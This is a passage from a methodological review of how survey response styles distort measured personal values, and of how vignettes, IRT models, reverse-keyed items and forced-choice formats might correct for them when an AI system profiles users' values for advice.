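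Part of that rise is probably artificial. Suppose two people answer 4 to every agreeableness item, but one rates the vignettes 2, 3 and 4 and the other rates them 3, 4 and 5. After recoding, the first gets 6 on every item and the second gets 4. If the difference came from a careless reading of the vignettes, the same error shifts all of that person's items together, which makes the items correlate more strongly and raises the reliability coefficient.

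Several of the corrected scores predicted other measures worse, although Weiss and Roberts had expected them to predict better. In the Philippines, the correlation between conscientiousness and bad behaviour at school or work weakened from −.51 to −.30, and the one for agreeableness weakened from −.50 to −.19. Correlations with life satisfaction mostly stayed close to zero. The five-trait model fitted the Philippine answers better after the correction, but still not acceptably.

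Weiss and Roberts suggest that the correlations fell because they had corrected the personality ratings but not the ratings of behaviour. If the same response style had affected both, correcting only one would weaken a correlation that was partly spurious. But noise from the vignettes would also weaken a real correlation. The corrected scores correlated with the original ones at only about .38 to .64, so the method changed many people's positions substantially, and there is no good evidence that it made them more accurate.

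### Vignettes about values

These tests concern health, health care and personality, so they bear on values only indirectly. There are reasons to expect values to be harder.

A PVQ item is already a portrait of a fictional person, so to calibrate it we'd have to introduce a second fictional person, Anna, and ask, oddly, how similar the person in the portrait is to her. It would be simpler to ask respondents how important a value is to them and to Anna, but this would change the questionnaire, and the scores would no longer be PVQ scores.

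King and colleagues expect people to agree about vignettes because vignettes describe concrete behaviour. But values are motives, and the same behaviour can express several of them. A man who lies to the police to protect his brother may seem loyal to one reader, obedient to his family to another, and dishonest to a third. We could state the motive by writing that loyalty is "very important" to him, but then readers have to decide what "very important" means, which is the problem the vignette was supposed to solve.

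Personality vignettes already show some of this difficulty. In Rwanda, only 26 percent of respondents put the three openness vignettes in the intended order, compared with 66 percent for conscientiousness. Weiss and Roberts cite a study of 8,582 Brazilian students that found the same contrast and attributed it to openness being less visible in behaviour.

Vignettes calibrate worst when people's reading of them depends on the value being measured. Somebody devoted to friends may think a woman who visits a sick friend once a week is doing the bare minimum, while somebody less devoted may admire her. Suppose P sees all the benevolence vignettes as 0.3 points less benevolent than the average reader does. P will rate them 0.3 points lower, and a correction that assumes P rates everything that much too low will wrongly raise P's own benevolence score from 0.8 to 1.1. If P instead assumes that the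 fictional people share P's own warm motives, the error goes the other way. More vignettes of the same kind wouldn't help, since P would misread those too.

Vignettes about a person giving something up might reduce the problem. From "She turned down a promotion to look after her father," the reader learns what she gave up and for what. But the vignette shows that she ranks benevolence above achievement, not how strongly she values benevolence, and how much a promotion is worth depends on where the reader lives.

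### Calibration questions without people

Benjamin and colleagues' questions about circles are calibration questions, a more general version of the same idea. Their main survey had 18 such questions, in sets of three with a low, a middle and a high level. Nine used short vignettes. The other nine used pictures, and people rated how dark a circle was, how curvy a line was, or how large a region was on the map of an invented continent.

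People's average ratings of the vignettes correlated at .39 with their average ratings of their own well-being, and the spreads of the two sets of ratings correlated at .46. For the pictures, both correlations were only .12. The difference may arise because people use the scale more consistently within the topic of well-being. It may also arise because they fill gaps in a vignette with details from their own lives, in which case correcting for the vignette ratings would remove real differences in well-being. Benjamin and colleagues can't tell how much each explanation contributes, and vignettes about values would raise the same doubt.

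Pictures, such as circles, avoid this problem but measure only the habits a person carries from topic to topic. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that these general habits account for about three fifths of the differences in scale use. The rest is specific to the topic, so a correction based on circles would leave it in the value profile.

The general habits seem real and fairly lasting. When people retook the survey, typically seven weeks later, about half the differences in shift and nearly 90 percent of the differences in stretch had persisted. A system could probably measure a user's stretch once and reuse it for a while, but it would have to measure the shift again along with the values. Benjamin and colleagues also asked people to rate their height from 0 to 100 and to state it in ordinary units. Correcting for scale use brought the two closer together. This is better evidence than improved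 reliability because it compares the corrected scores with a fact outside the rating scale, even if that fact is self-reported.

Calibration hardly changed the links between life satisfaction and demographics, but it changed several of the links for anxiety, because people differed more in how they used the scale near the average anxiety answer than near the average life satisfaction answer. Removing both differences in scale use and chance errors cut the estimated inequality in well-being by more than half.

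These results come from the working paper's December 2023 version. The Unjournal's November 2025 evaluation, *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being*, describes that version as interim, with updates to come. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation package*, the reviewer Caspar Kaiser calls the method a major innovation but asks for more diverse and reliable samples. The respondents were paid online workers in the United States. Of the 5,970 who completed the survey, the team excluded those who skipped demographic questions or failed its quality checks.

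### Correcting one person

Calibration questions have an advantage over ordinary unrelated questions for estimating an individual's shift. With 15 unrelated questions, real differences of opinion gave an error of about 0.26 points in that estimate. If the true answers are the same for everyone, only slips remain, and slips of half a point would give an error of 0.5/√15, or 0.13. The error would be larger in practice because people also have habits specific to circles or lines, which would affect three questions about circles in the same way.

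Benjamin and colleagues nonetheless warn that correcting one person's scores with a small number of calibration questions gives biased and noisy results. Their own methods instead estimate averages, variances and correlations for groups. Some of the bias comes from dividing by an uncertain estimate of the person's stretch. Suppose a user's stretch is really 1, but the estimate is equally likely to be 0.7 or 1.3. Dividing by these numbers multiplies the user's priorities by 1.43 or 0.77, so the corrected priorities are 10 percent too strong on average, even though the estimate itself is right on average.

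More questions would reduce the error but require more patience from the user. Menold and colleagues needed 35 vignettes to cover seven questions with five answers each, and they split them among the respondents to reduce the workload. A personalization system can't do that, because it needs each user's own ratings. Three vignettes for each of Schwartz's ten values would require 30 vignettes. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, people spent 16 to 18 seconds on each written vignette, so 30 would take eight or nine minutes, compared with five or six for the 21-item PVQ. The 19 narrower values would require 57 vignettes, the same as the number of items in the long PVQ, and these would take about a quarter of an hour.

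Respondents took only about eight seconds per photograph, but values such as commitment to tradition are hard to show in a photograph. At that pace, nine questions about circles, lines and maps would take little more than a minute. Users may not see how questions about circles relate to career advice, and those who answer carelessly will make their own profiles worse.

The AI should therefore ask for calibration only when it could change the advice. A user with E's widely spread scores has a clear order of priorities, which is enough for most dilemmas. For a user with the scores that M and W share, calibration is worth the extra minute. If that user also rates light and dark circles close to the middle, the user is more likely to resemble M, and the AI has some reason to treat the small gap between benevolence and power as a real preference.

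## Models that estimate the value and the habit together

Vignettes and circles make a survey longer. Item response theory (IRT), which Ulitzsch and colleagues used to reanalyse the love study, can estimate a person's habit from the ordinary ratings if many other people have answered the same questionnaire. Statisticians model how a value and a habit together produce each answer, then search for the values and habits that best fit the answers people gave.

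### One question and one hidden trait

Take the statement "I like helping the people around me", with five answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and give these answers the category scores −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. In the partial credit model, a standard IRT model, the probability of each answer is proportional to

exp(category score × value + item constant)

Each answer to each statement has its own constant, because some statements are easier to agree with than others. Suppose that all the constants are zero and that a person's value is 0.5 on the model's own scale, where people typically differ by about 1. The formula gives 0.37, 0.61, 1, 1.65 and 2.72 for answers 1 through 5. Dividing each number by their total, 6.34, gives the probability of each answer. The person would pick 5 about 43 percent of the time, and their answers to many such statements would average 3.9.

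### Adding the habit

In 2009, Bolt and Johnson treated response style as a second hidden trait. Johnson and Bolt (2010), in *On the Use of Factor-Analytic Multinomial Logit Item Response Models*, showed how to separate trait and style even if the two are correlated. The formula becomes

exp(category score × value + style score × habit + item constant)

The style scores mark the answers that a habit favours. They are (1, 0, 0, 0, 1) for extreme responding, (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) for midpoint responding and (0, 0, 0, 1, 1) for acquiescence. The table shows how a habit of 1 affects the answers of someone whose value stays at 0.5.

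| Habit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 10% | 16% | 26% | 43% | 3.9 |
| Extreme | 9% | 5% | 9% | 14% | 63% | 4.2 |
| Midpoint | 5% | 8% | 34% | 20% | 34% | 3.7 |
| Acquiescent | 3% | 4% | 7% | 32% | 53% | 4.3 |

The model estimates a person's habit from the whole distribution of their answers as well as the average. The extreme responder in the table averages 4.2, and so does somebody with a value of 0.7 and no habit. But the extreme responder answers 4 about 14 percent of the time and 1 about 9 percent, while the person with no habit answers 4 about 26 percent of the time and 1 about 3 percent. Telling them apart takes more than one answer, but a few dozen are enough.

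The model can also distinguish M from W, even though their scores are identical. On a six-point scale with category scores from −2.5 to 2.5, a respondent like W, with a value of 0.14 and no habit, has the same 3.9 average as a respondent like M, with a value of 0.36 and a habit of 2 that favours the two middle answers. But the respondent like M picks 3 or 4 about three quarters of the time, compared with about a third for the one like W. Based on this difference, the model would give M the stronger priority.

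This works only if people without a habit all spread their answers equally widely. If W is more consistent than most people and answers 3 or 4 throughout, the model will count that consistency as a midpoint habit and exaggerate W's priorities.

These models estimate people's response habits only roughly. Zhang and Wang (2020), in *Validity of Three IRT Models for Measuring and Controlling Extreme and Midpoint Response Styles*, compared the estimates with habits measured on separate questions chosen for that purpose and found correlations from 0.22 to 0.65. All three models they tested still removed much of the habits' effect from the trait scores, so a model can be useful for correcting a group's scores even if it is poor at identifying who has which habit.

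### Habits as moved thresholds

An extreme habit also moves a person's thresholds inwards. In the example, the probability of a 5 divided by the probability of a 4 is exp(value + extreme habit). The two answers are therefore equally likely at a value of 0 without the habit, and at a value of −1 with a habit of 1. The same habit moves the threshold between 1 and 2 from 0 to +1.

Some researchers therefore leave out the second trait and give each person their own thresholds. Henninger and Meiser showed that the two approaches are versions of the same model, using a framework that Henninger describes in *Psychometric modeling as a tool to investigate heterogeneous response scale use* (2019). The approaches differ in what the analyst has to assume. With style scores, the analyst decides in advance which answers each habit favours, and researchers disagree about which those are. For example, Henninger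 lists both 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 as scores for acquiescence.

Her own model lets a person's thresholds move in almost any pattern, so it can pick up habits that no analyst thought of in advance. But the movements must add up to zero, which means the model treats any uniform movement as part of the value, and a shift like A's stays in the profile.

### Decision trees

The rival family of models splits an answer into a series of decisions. Lucci and colleagues describe the tree that Böckenholt proposed in 2012 for five-point scales. The respondent first decides whether to choose the middle answer. If not, they choose a side and then decide whether to go to the endpoint. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability of the answer at its end.

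Suppose someone answering on a five-point scale chooses the midpoint 20 percent of the time. When they don't, they agree 70 percent of the time, and they choose the endpoint over the milder answer 40 percent of the time. The probability of a 5 is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about 22 percent, and the probability of a 4 is about 34 percent. If a stronger habit of choosing extremes raises the endpoint probability from 40 to 60 percent, these two probabilities swap, but the person still agrees 56 percent of the time overall.

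In the additive model (the one with style scores), the extreme habit affects agreement. In the table above, a habit of 1 raises the share of 4s and 5s from 69 to 78 percent, because the endpoint on the person's own side gains most. Nobody has settled the psychological question of whether a preference for endpoints can turn a disagreement into an agreement.

A six-point scale has no middle answer, so the tree needs a different shape. In *Accounting for response styles in rating data using IRT and IRTree models* (Meiser, Ulitzsch and Henninger, 2026), the respondent first chooses between the lower side (1, 2 and 3) and the upper side (4, 5 and 6). The second choice is between the answer nearest the middle (3 or 4) and the other two on that side. Respondents who don't choose 3 or 4 then choose between the endpoint and its neighbour. In the additive model, the style scores become 1, 0, 0, 0,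 0, 1 for favouring the endpoints and 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 for favouring the answers nearest the middle.

The PVQ doesn't quite fit this tree. Its third answer is "a little like me", which the tree would treat as a rejection of the portrait. A tree for the PVQ should probably separate answers 1 and 2 from the other four, but that split would need testing.

Early trees let the trait affect only the choice of side and attributed everything else to habits. This is a serious flaw for value profiles, because people who care deeply about something have good reason to choose the endpoint. In simulations that Meiser and colleagues cite, such trees counted real differences in the trait as response style when statements were too easy or too hard to agree with. Newer trees let the trait influence every decision. When Meiser and colleagues fitted one to 477 people's ratings of how well they monitor their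 own thinking, the trait's average weight was 2.96 for the choice of side, 2.02 for the middle and 1.32 for the endpoint. They warn that quirks of individual statements can produce similar differences. If the pattern is real, the side a person chooses is better evidence of the trait than how extreme their answer is.

In *A new model for Acquiescence*, Plieninger and Heck (2018) treat agreement as a mixture, in which an agreeing answer comes from either the trait or acquiescence. If acquiescence decides 20 percent of someone's answers, and the trait alone would lead to agreement 60 percent of the time, the person agrees 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68 percent of the time. Under this model, acquiescence isn't a constant shift, because it changes only answers that would otherwise be disagreement.

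Another kind of model sorts people into classes, such as extreme and ordinary responders. Everyone in a class gets the same correction, although people's habits vary by degree. The classes may not carry over to other topics. When Lucci and colleagues grouped people by the answers they preferred, 14 percent fell into the extreme group on the anxiety scale and 23 percent on the scale for openness to feelings.

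### What separates a habit from a value

Acquiescence is the hardest habit to separate from the value, because its style scores (0, 0, 0, 1, 1) rise with the category scores (−2 to 2). The two lists correlate at .87, so a stronger habit and a higher value have nearly the same effect on the answers. Reverse-keyed statements would separate the two effects, but Meiser and colleagues had none among their eight statements and therefore left acquiescence out of their analysis. The PVQ has none either, so a more sophisticated model doesn't help with A.

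The scores for extreme responding (1, 0, 0, 0, 1) are uncorrelated with the category scores, which makes this habit much easier to find. Asking about several traits also helps, because ambition mainly affects answers about achievement and power, while a habit of extreme responding affects answers about all ten values. Zhang and Wang's models measured habits better when they analysed two scales together. Meiser and colleagues add that the traits should preferably be only moderately correlated, that statements should differ in how easy they are to agree with, and that answers shouldn't crowd at one end. The PVQ's range of values is an advantage, but its answers lean toward the "like me" end of the scale.

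These models also rely on restrictions that the analyst chooses. Many assume that a habit affects every statement equally, but *Modeling Response Styles in Cross-Country Self-Reports* (2019) found that, in an international survey of teachers, statements about their own effectiveness triggered more extreme responding than statements about their need for training. Habits may also grow stronger as people tire. Merhof and Meiser (2023), in *Dynamic Response Strategies*, built a tree model that allows for such changes. In one application to a longer test, the influence of habits increased relative to that of the trait as the test went on. If that also happens on the 57-item PVQ, a model that treats the habit as constant will correct the early answers too much and the late ones too little.

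These models usually set the zero point of the habit at the sample's average, so if everyone in the sample favours the endpoints, a person who favours them to an average degree scores zero.

### Choosing the wrong model

Schoenmakers, Tijmstra and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting for Extreme Response Style*, simulated answers to four-point questions from two groups that were equal on the trait. In some conditions, the second group's habit of choosing extreme answers was one standard deviation stronger. They estimated the second group's average with the model that had generated the data, the rival model, and a model that ignored habits. The results below are for ten questions that most people tended to disagree with. The true difference between the groups is zero, so any nonzero result is an error, measured in standard deviations of the trait.

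| Model that generated the answers | Habit ignored | Tree | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model | −0.51 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Tree | −0.34 | 0.00 | +0.18 |

Using the wrong model was still better than using none, but the tree model corrected too little and the additive model too much. When answers centred on the middle of the scale, the averages were right with every model, though the wrong ones still misestimated how much people in the second group differed from each other. When the groups had equally strong habits on average, the group results were accurate throughout, but individual scores were still biased. Fitting a style model to data without response habits did almost no harm.

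The models can differ in the same way on real data. Schoenmakers and colleagues compared the mathematics work ethic of 2,863 students in Costa Rica and 3,389 in Malaysia. The Malaysian average was 0.36 standard deviations lower with a model that ignored response habits, 0.15 lower with the tree model, and 0.03 lower with the additive model, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers chose these countries because the models gave different results for them, so such differences between models may be unusual.

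*How Extreme Is It Anyways?* (Schoenmakers, Tijmstra and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models with and without an extreme habit fit 1,457 datasets from PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds. Each dataset contained one country's answers to one four-point scale in one year. In the overall comparison, a model with the habit fitted better than the model without it for every dataset, and a tree model fitted best in 80.5 percent of cases. This is strong evidence that students differ in something besides the trait, but weaker evidence that the difference is purely a habit, because adding a second hidden trait can also improve fit by compensating for other errors in the first model. In the tree models, the correlation between the habit and the trait averaged about zero, though it varied across scales. The average is reassuring because the bias in Plieninger's simulations was largest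 when the two were correlated.

Fit is a less reliable guide to choosing between models in small samples. Schoenmakers, Bolsinova and Tijmstra (2025), in *Distinguishing Between Models for Extreme and Midpoint Response Styles*, simulated 250 to 1,000 people answering 10 or 20 five-point questions. They tested whether two common measures of fit, AIC and BIC, could show if extreme and midpoint responding were opposites or separate habits. Both measures penalize extra parameters, BIC more heavily. When the habits were opposites, both selected the right model nearly every time. When the habits were separate, AIC selected the right model in over 90 percent of cases, but BIC did so in only about two thirds. In some conditions with weak habits, few people and few questions, BIC never detected the separate habits. In data from 28,925 Spanish students, the model with separate habits did better on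 both measures, which agrees with Weijters's Belgian data.

The choice between a tree and an additive model may matter less within one population. In Meiser and colleagues' data, the two models' estimates correlated at .997 for one trait and .993 for the other. This is compatible with the gap between Costa Rica and Malaysia, because a correlation within one sample doesn't reveal errors that affect a whole group. A value profile also compares different values within one person. That comparison could be more sensitive to the model, because benevolence ratings tend to be high and power ratings low, and trees and additive models differ at the two ends of the scale.

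### Shrinkage toward the average

IRT models change a person's scores in two ways that are easy to confuse, and the first is the correction for the habit. In Henninger's example with 2,112 respondents, the fifth with the weakest habit of choosing extreme answers never used the endpoints, while the fifth with the strongest habit used them more than any other answer. The model moved the trait scores of the strong group toward the middle and those of the weak group outward. *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?* also points out that people with the most pronounced habits gain most from this correction.

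The second change happens even without any habit. Most software combines a person's answers with what is typical in the population, which pulls uncertain scores toward the average. In the simplest case,

estimate = *w* × own score + (1 − *w*) × population average

where *w* is the variance of people's true priorities divided by that variance plus the error variance. If priorities typically differ by 0.6 points between people and the error in a score is typically 0.5 points, *w* is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.25), or 0.59.

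Over a whole population, shrinkage makes the estimates more accurate, because many unusual scores are partly due to error. But it makes them less accurate for people who really are unusual. Suppose a user scores +1.0 on power and +0.3 on benevolence, while the population averages are −0.8 and +0.5. Shrinkage changes the user's scores to +0.26 and +0.38, so benevolence now ranks above power. An AI would then advise this user as if their priorities were more conventional than their answers suggest. A user from a small community with its own values would have the same problem if the calibration sample contained few people like them.

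The estimate of a person's habit also shrinks toward the average, especially when they have answered few questions. People who strongly favor extreme answers therefore get too little correction at first.

The alternative, maximum likelihood, uses only the person's own answers. It avoids the pull toward the average, but its estimates are noisier, and somebody who gives the top answer to every portrait for a value gets an infinite score for that value. A system that has to use shrinkage should at least keep the unshrunk order of the values alongside the shrunken one. If the two orders differ, as they do for this user, asking the user which value matters more is better than relying on either.

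### Scoring one new user

These models can't be fitted to a single person, because the item constants have to come from a calibration sample. The sample must be large enough that someone has chosen every answer to every statement. In Meiser and colleagues' study, none of the 477 respondents picked the lowest answer to one of the statements, so the model couldn't estimate how likely that answer was. Schoenmakers and colleagues required at least 1,000 respondents for each of their PISA datasets. Sample size isn't a major obstacle for the PVQ, since tens of thousands of Europeans have completed it. Fitting can be slow, as Sorokowski and Kowal found, but a company would do it once and then score each new user with the constants fixed. The sample should resemble the users in country, language and way of answering, because all of these affect response styles.

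The five-point model gives a rough idea of how many answers are needed to measure a person's extreme habit. For a person with a value of 0.5 and no habit, each answer adds about 0.19 units of information about the habit, after allowing for the value also being unknown. The standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the total information, so it is about 0.7 after 10 answers, 0.5 after 21 and 0.3 after 57. People typically differ by 1 on this scale, so 10 answers separate only the most extreme responders from the rest, while the 57-item PVQ could measure the habit fairly well. These figures assume that the model is right and that its constants are known exactly, so real errors will be larger.

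These models can use every answer to estimate a person's response habit, but only two or three answers in the 21-item PVQ measure any one value.

An adaptive questionnaire chooses each question based on the previous answers, usually to get as much information as possible about the values from few questions. This choice also affects how much the answers reveal about the habit. If a person's value is 2 instead of 0.5, nearly all their answers are 5s with or without a habit, and the information each answer gives about the habit drops from 0.19 to 0.017. Twenty such answers reveal less about the habit than two answers to statements the person is less sure about. A short adaptive questionnaire should therefore include some portraits that are neither clearly like nor clearly unlike the user, spread over several values, and it shouldn't stop as soon as the order of the values seems clear.

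After about ten questions, a system would do better to assume that the respondent has an average habit and report wide margins of error than to apply an individual correction. After 21 questions, a cautious correction for extreme responding is reasonable, and with the long PVQ it is probably worth making. More portraits of the same kind won't help correct for acquiescence, no matter how the software selects them.

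## Questions that ask people to choose or rank

Rescaling, vignettes and response models all keep the original rating questions. Researchers can also change the questions, either by pairing each statement with its opposite or by asking people to choose between statements instead of rating them.

### Pairing statements with their opposites

A balanced questionnaire has as many reverse-keyed statements as ordinary ones. On a six-point scale, researchers score a reversed statement by subtracting the answer from 7. In the shift-and-stretch model, the two scores are

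original: 3.5 + *a* + *s* × *p*

reversed: 7 − (3.5 + *a* − *s* × *p*) = 3.5 − *a* + *s* × *p*

and their average is 3.5 + *s* × *p*. A habit of agreeing raises one score and lowers the other by the same amount, so the two effects cancel. Martin, Engelland and Collier (2011), in *Assessing the Impact of Acquiescence*, describe this as the predominant way of explicitly controlling for acquiescence.

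A answers 5.0 to the portrait of a helpful person and 3.4 to its opposite. The second answer is reversed to 3.6, so the two average 4.3, the same as P's score. Centring also gives A the same profile as P, but unlike balancing, it removes real differences in level. With balancing, the plain respondent who really cares more, and answers 5.0 and 2.0, keeps a score of 5.0. E still has a stretched score of 5.1, and M a compressed score of 3.9.

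Reversed statements can also break ties at the top of the scale. The respondent with a stretch of 2 and a shift of 1.5 gave 6s for both benevolence and self-direction. If asked about the opposites, the same person would answer 3 and 4, which puts benevolence ahead by half a point.

The opposites are difficult to write. Solís Salazar lists three ways to use negation, such as describing people as "not honest", "dishonest" or "not dishonest". A respondent who misses a "not" undoes the correction. If P reads "It is not important to her to help people" without the "not", P answers 4.3 to both statements. Reversing the second answer gives 2.7, which brings the average to 3.5, so P seems to have no particular priority for benevolence. A misreading distorts the score more when the priority is stronger.

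*Misresponse to survey questions* (Baumgartner, Weijters and Pieters) distinguishes errors caused by negation, by opposite concepts such as "dishonest", and by reversal relative to the other items. Some people aren't motivated to read each item closely, but attentive readers make mistakes too. *Reversed Item Bias* (Weijters, Baumgartner and Schillewaert, 2013) lists confirmation bias as one cause, meaning that people tend to think of evidence for whatever a statement describes. *Misresponse to reversed and negated items in surveys* (Weijters and Baumgartner) still recommends reversed items, but with caution, because they can lower reliability and make the structure of the answers harder to interpret.

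Values are also hard to measure this way because a person can be indifferent to something without opposing it. Schwartz's older questionnaire, the Schwartz Value Survey, has separate answers for these, 0 for "not important" and −1 for "opposed to my values". Someone who doesn't mind whether she is rich can consistently reject both "She wants to be rich" and "She thinks money ruins people", because the second statement expresses opposition to wealth. An acquiescence correction would wrongly treat those two answers as a habit of disagreeing.

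### Choosing instead of rating

In a forced-choice question, people read two or more statements and pick the one that describes them best. One question might put a portrait of somebody who wants to be rich next to a portrait of somebody who wants to help others. Even if a person's rating habits influenced how they thought about both portraits, the choice would depend only on the difference:

(3.5 + *a* + *s* × *p*₁) − (3.5 + *a* + *s* × *p*₂) = *s* × (*p*₁ − *p*₂)

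When people choose which of two portraits is more like them, a habit of rating everything higher or lower doesn't affect the result, because it shifts both portraits equally. A habit of exaggerating the differences between ratings doesn't affect it either, because the same portrait still comes out ahead. Someone who tends to agree with every statement can't agree with both portraits, and someone who favours the ends of a rating scale has no endpoints to pick.

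Paired comparison has a person choose between the two values in every possible pair, and each value's score is the number of times the person chooses it. Four values make six pairs, and P's scores are 3 for benevolence, 2 for self-direction, 1 for security and 0 for power. A ranking gives the same six results in a single answer. But a ranking is always consistent, whereas somebody answering separate pairs may prefer benevolence to self-direction, self-direction to security, and security to benevolence. This circle is useful because it suggests that the three values are close or that the person wasn't paying attention.

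Best-worst scaling asks for the most and the least important item in a small set. Lee, Soutar and Louviere, in *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz's Values*, used it for Schwartz's ten values, each represented by three short terms. One answer in their illustration marks protecting the environment, beauty and unity with nature as most important, and being successful, capable and ambitious as least important. The score for a value is

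(times chosen as most important − times chosen as least important) / times shown

and runs from −1 to +1.

With four values, there are four possible sets of three. Each value appears three times, and each pair of values appears together twice. Without noise, P answers as follows:

| Set | Most important | Least important |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence, self-direction, security | Benevolence | Security |
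| Benevolence, self-direction, power | Benevolence | Power |
| Benevolence, security, power | Benevolence | Power |
| Self-direction, security, power | Self-direction | Power |

Benevolence scores (3 − 0)/3 = 1, self-direction (1 − 0)/3 = 0.33, security (0 − 1)/3 = −0.33 and power (0 − 3)/3 = −1. E, M and A make the same choices, so they get the same scores.

Questions that ask people to choose are also prone to bias, such as a tendency to pick whatever comes first in a list. A later study by Lee, Soutar and colleagues, *An Examination of the Relationship between Values and Holiday Benefits across Cultures*, presented the values in each set in random order. People can still favour the top of the list, but random ordering spreads that advantage over all the values.

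### What the counts leave out

P's four best-worst scores sum to zero, as everyone's do. Like centred ratings, they contain no information about how much a person cares overall.

W also gets 1, 0.33, −0.33 and −1, although W is nearly indifferent. In real answers, W would choose less consistently than P. Suppose the importance people feel varies by about half a point each time they consider a value. P would then pick benevolence over self-direction 76 percent of the time, and W 64 percent. M would choose as P does, because M's habit affects only how M uses a rating scale. Repeated choices can therefore distinguish M from W, which their ratings could not.

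Telling M and W apart this way takes many questions, though. If each answered all six pairs four times, M would choose the value that matters more to M in about 21 of the 24 answers, and W would choose the one that matters more to W in about 17 or 18. Each count would typically vary by about two either way by chance. M's answers could also look like W's if M answered carelessly.

Some apparent preferences come from the question format itself. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports a test in which GPT-4o compared the value of human lives in different countries. The model valued them equally on a five-point scale with a neutral answer, but favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale without one. Because the test used a model, it can't show how often the same thing happens with human respondents. The risk is clearest for somebody like W, since a forced choice records even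 a tiny leaning as a preference.

Adding an "equally important" answer would help, but people would then have to decide how close two values must be to count as equal. Respondents who favor the middle of a scale could choose that answer often, which would bring back midpoint responding. Asking *how much* more important one value is than another would likewise bring back differences in how far people stretch their answers toward the ends of the scale.

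Paired comparison also needs a lot of questions, 45 for ten values and 171 for 19. Best-worst sets are more efficient because choosing the most and least important of six items determines nine of the 15 possible comparisons. The most important item ranks above the other five, and the least important ranks below four more. Lee and her collaborators used 11 such sets, and their questionnaire took 12 minutes less on average than an otherwise identical one in which people rated the 57 items of Schwartz's older survey.

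### Estimating levels from choices

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2011), in *Item Response Modeling of Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, argue that the main problem is how researchers score the choices. Their alternative builds on the psychologist Louis Thurstone's idea from the 1920s that each option has a certain appeal at the moment of choice, and that people take the option with the greater appeal. In Thurstonian IRT, the appeal of a statement depends on the trait it measures plus random variation. For statement 1 about trait *x* and statement 2 about trait *y*,

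probability of choosing statement 1 = Φ[(*c* + λ₁*x* − λ₂*y*) / √(ψ₁² + ψ₂²)]

where *c* is the difference in general appeal, each λ is how strongly a statement reflects its trait, each ψ² is the size of the random variation, and Φ is the standard normal curve's cumulative probability. As with other IRT models, researchers first estimate the statements' properties from a large sample.

Let *c* be 0, both λs 0.8 and both ψ²s 0.36. A person with benevolence at 1 and power at 0 picks the benevolence statement 83 percent of the time. If both traits are one unit higher, the probability is still 83 percent, because it depends only on the difference between them. If the power statement is reversed to describe somebody who doesn't care about power, λ₂ becomes −0.8 and the probability depends on the *sum* of the two traits. Raising both by one unit then increases it from 83 percent to nearly 100 percent.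 If a questionnaire contains both kinds of pair, the model can estimate the two levels from their sum and difference.

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares tested this with simulated answers to questionnaires measuring two traits. When half the pairs combined statements keyed in opposite directions, the estimates correlated with the true traits at about .87 for the shorter questionnaire and .92 for the longer one. When all statements were keyed in the same direction, the correlation was only about .6 for unrelated traits and .35 for positively related ones, and doubling the number of questions hardly helped.

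*On the Statistical and Practical Limitations of Thurstonian IRT Models* (Bürkner, Schulte and Holling, 2019) reports the same weakness with three to five traits and statements in groups of three. When three traits were unrelated and all statements were keyed in the same direction, the model typically estimated correlations of about −.4 between the traits. Scores that sum to a constant would correlate at −.5, so the model corrected little of the problem.

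With 30 traits, statements that all measured their traits in the same direction worked well. Reliability, here the squared correlation between true and estimated scores, was .87 when the traits were unrelated and .91 when they had a realistic mixture of correlations. It fell to .70 when every pair of traits correlated at .3.

The reason is that choices leave out a person's average level, which matters less when it varies little. If traits have a variance of 1 and all correlate at ρ, the variance of a person's average over *k* traits is

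ρ + (1 − ρ) / *k*

For 30 unrelated traits, the proportion lost is 0.03, which is almost nothing. If the 30 traits correlate with each other at 0.3, it rises to 0.32, and adding more traits can never bring it below 0.3.

Schwartz's ten or 19 values fall between the five and 30 traits that Bürkner and colleagues simulated. If the average correlation of .27 between values in Borg and Bardi's European data reflects real differences in how strongly people hold values overall, choices between statements worded in the same direction miss about a third of the variation in each value. This limits their accuracy as much as it limits the accuracy of centred ratings. If the correlation mostly reflects acquiescence, they miss less. Thurstonian IRT therefore doesn't settle the dispute over people's average ratings unless the questionnaire includes reversed statements.

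Bürkner and colleagues make a strong case against reversed statements in hiring, where applicants can easily see which answer looks bad. Their objection applies less to people who want useful advice and have little reason to fake. But reversed statements also make the task harder. In a study Bürkner and colleagues cite, only 76 percent of respondents said they had no difficulty keeping three statements in mind. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares recommend using words with the opposite meaning instead of plain negations.

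The estimates are also least certain for very high and very low scores. Advice on a dilemma usually needs only the order of the values and a rough idea of the gaps between them, so simple counts with a warning about close results may be enough.

### How ratings and choices compare

Choosing between statements gives less information per statement than rating them. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares gave 438 British volunteers 60 personality statements in groups of three. People rated the statements in each group, then immediately chose the ones most and least like them. Reliability was between .78 and .84 for the ratings and between .60 and .77 for the choices. Under the usual formula relating reliability to test length, raising reliability from .70 to .80 takes about 70 percent more questions. Correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from .69 to .82, but they may be somewhat too high because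 people had just rated the same statements.

Lee, Sneddon, Schwartz and colleagues developed a choice-based measure of the 19 narrower values and confirmed that it was reliable when people took it twice (*Testing and Extending Schwartz Refined Value Theory Using a Best–Worst Scaling Approach*).

In the earlier study, Lee, Soutar and Louviere tested how well each format predicts behaviour. They randomly assigned members of an Australian online panel to rate Schwartz's values (202 people) or to complete the best-worst task (404 people). Benevolence came first and power last in both groups. Everyone also reported how often they did 20 things, two for each value, which gave 200 correlations between values and behaviours.

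With raw ratings, 111 of these correlations were statistically significant, including 55 between a behaviour and a value that was neither its own nor a neighbour on Schwartz's circle. Nearly every value correlated with nearly every behaviour, as would happen if people who give high ratings to values also give high ratings to how often they do things. Best-worst scores reduced the 55 to eight, and ratings corrected for each person's average reduced it to seven, about as many as chance alone would produce. Choices therefore clearly did better than raw ratings at linking values to the right behaviours, but no better than the corrected ratings, which take one line of code to compute.

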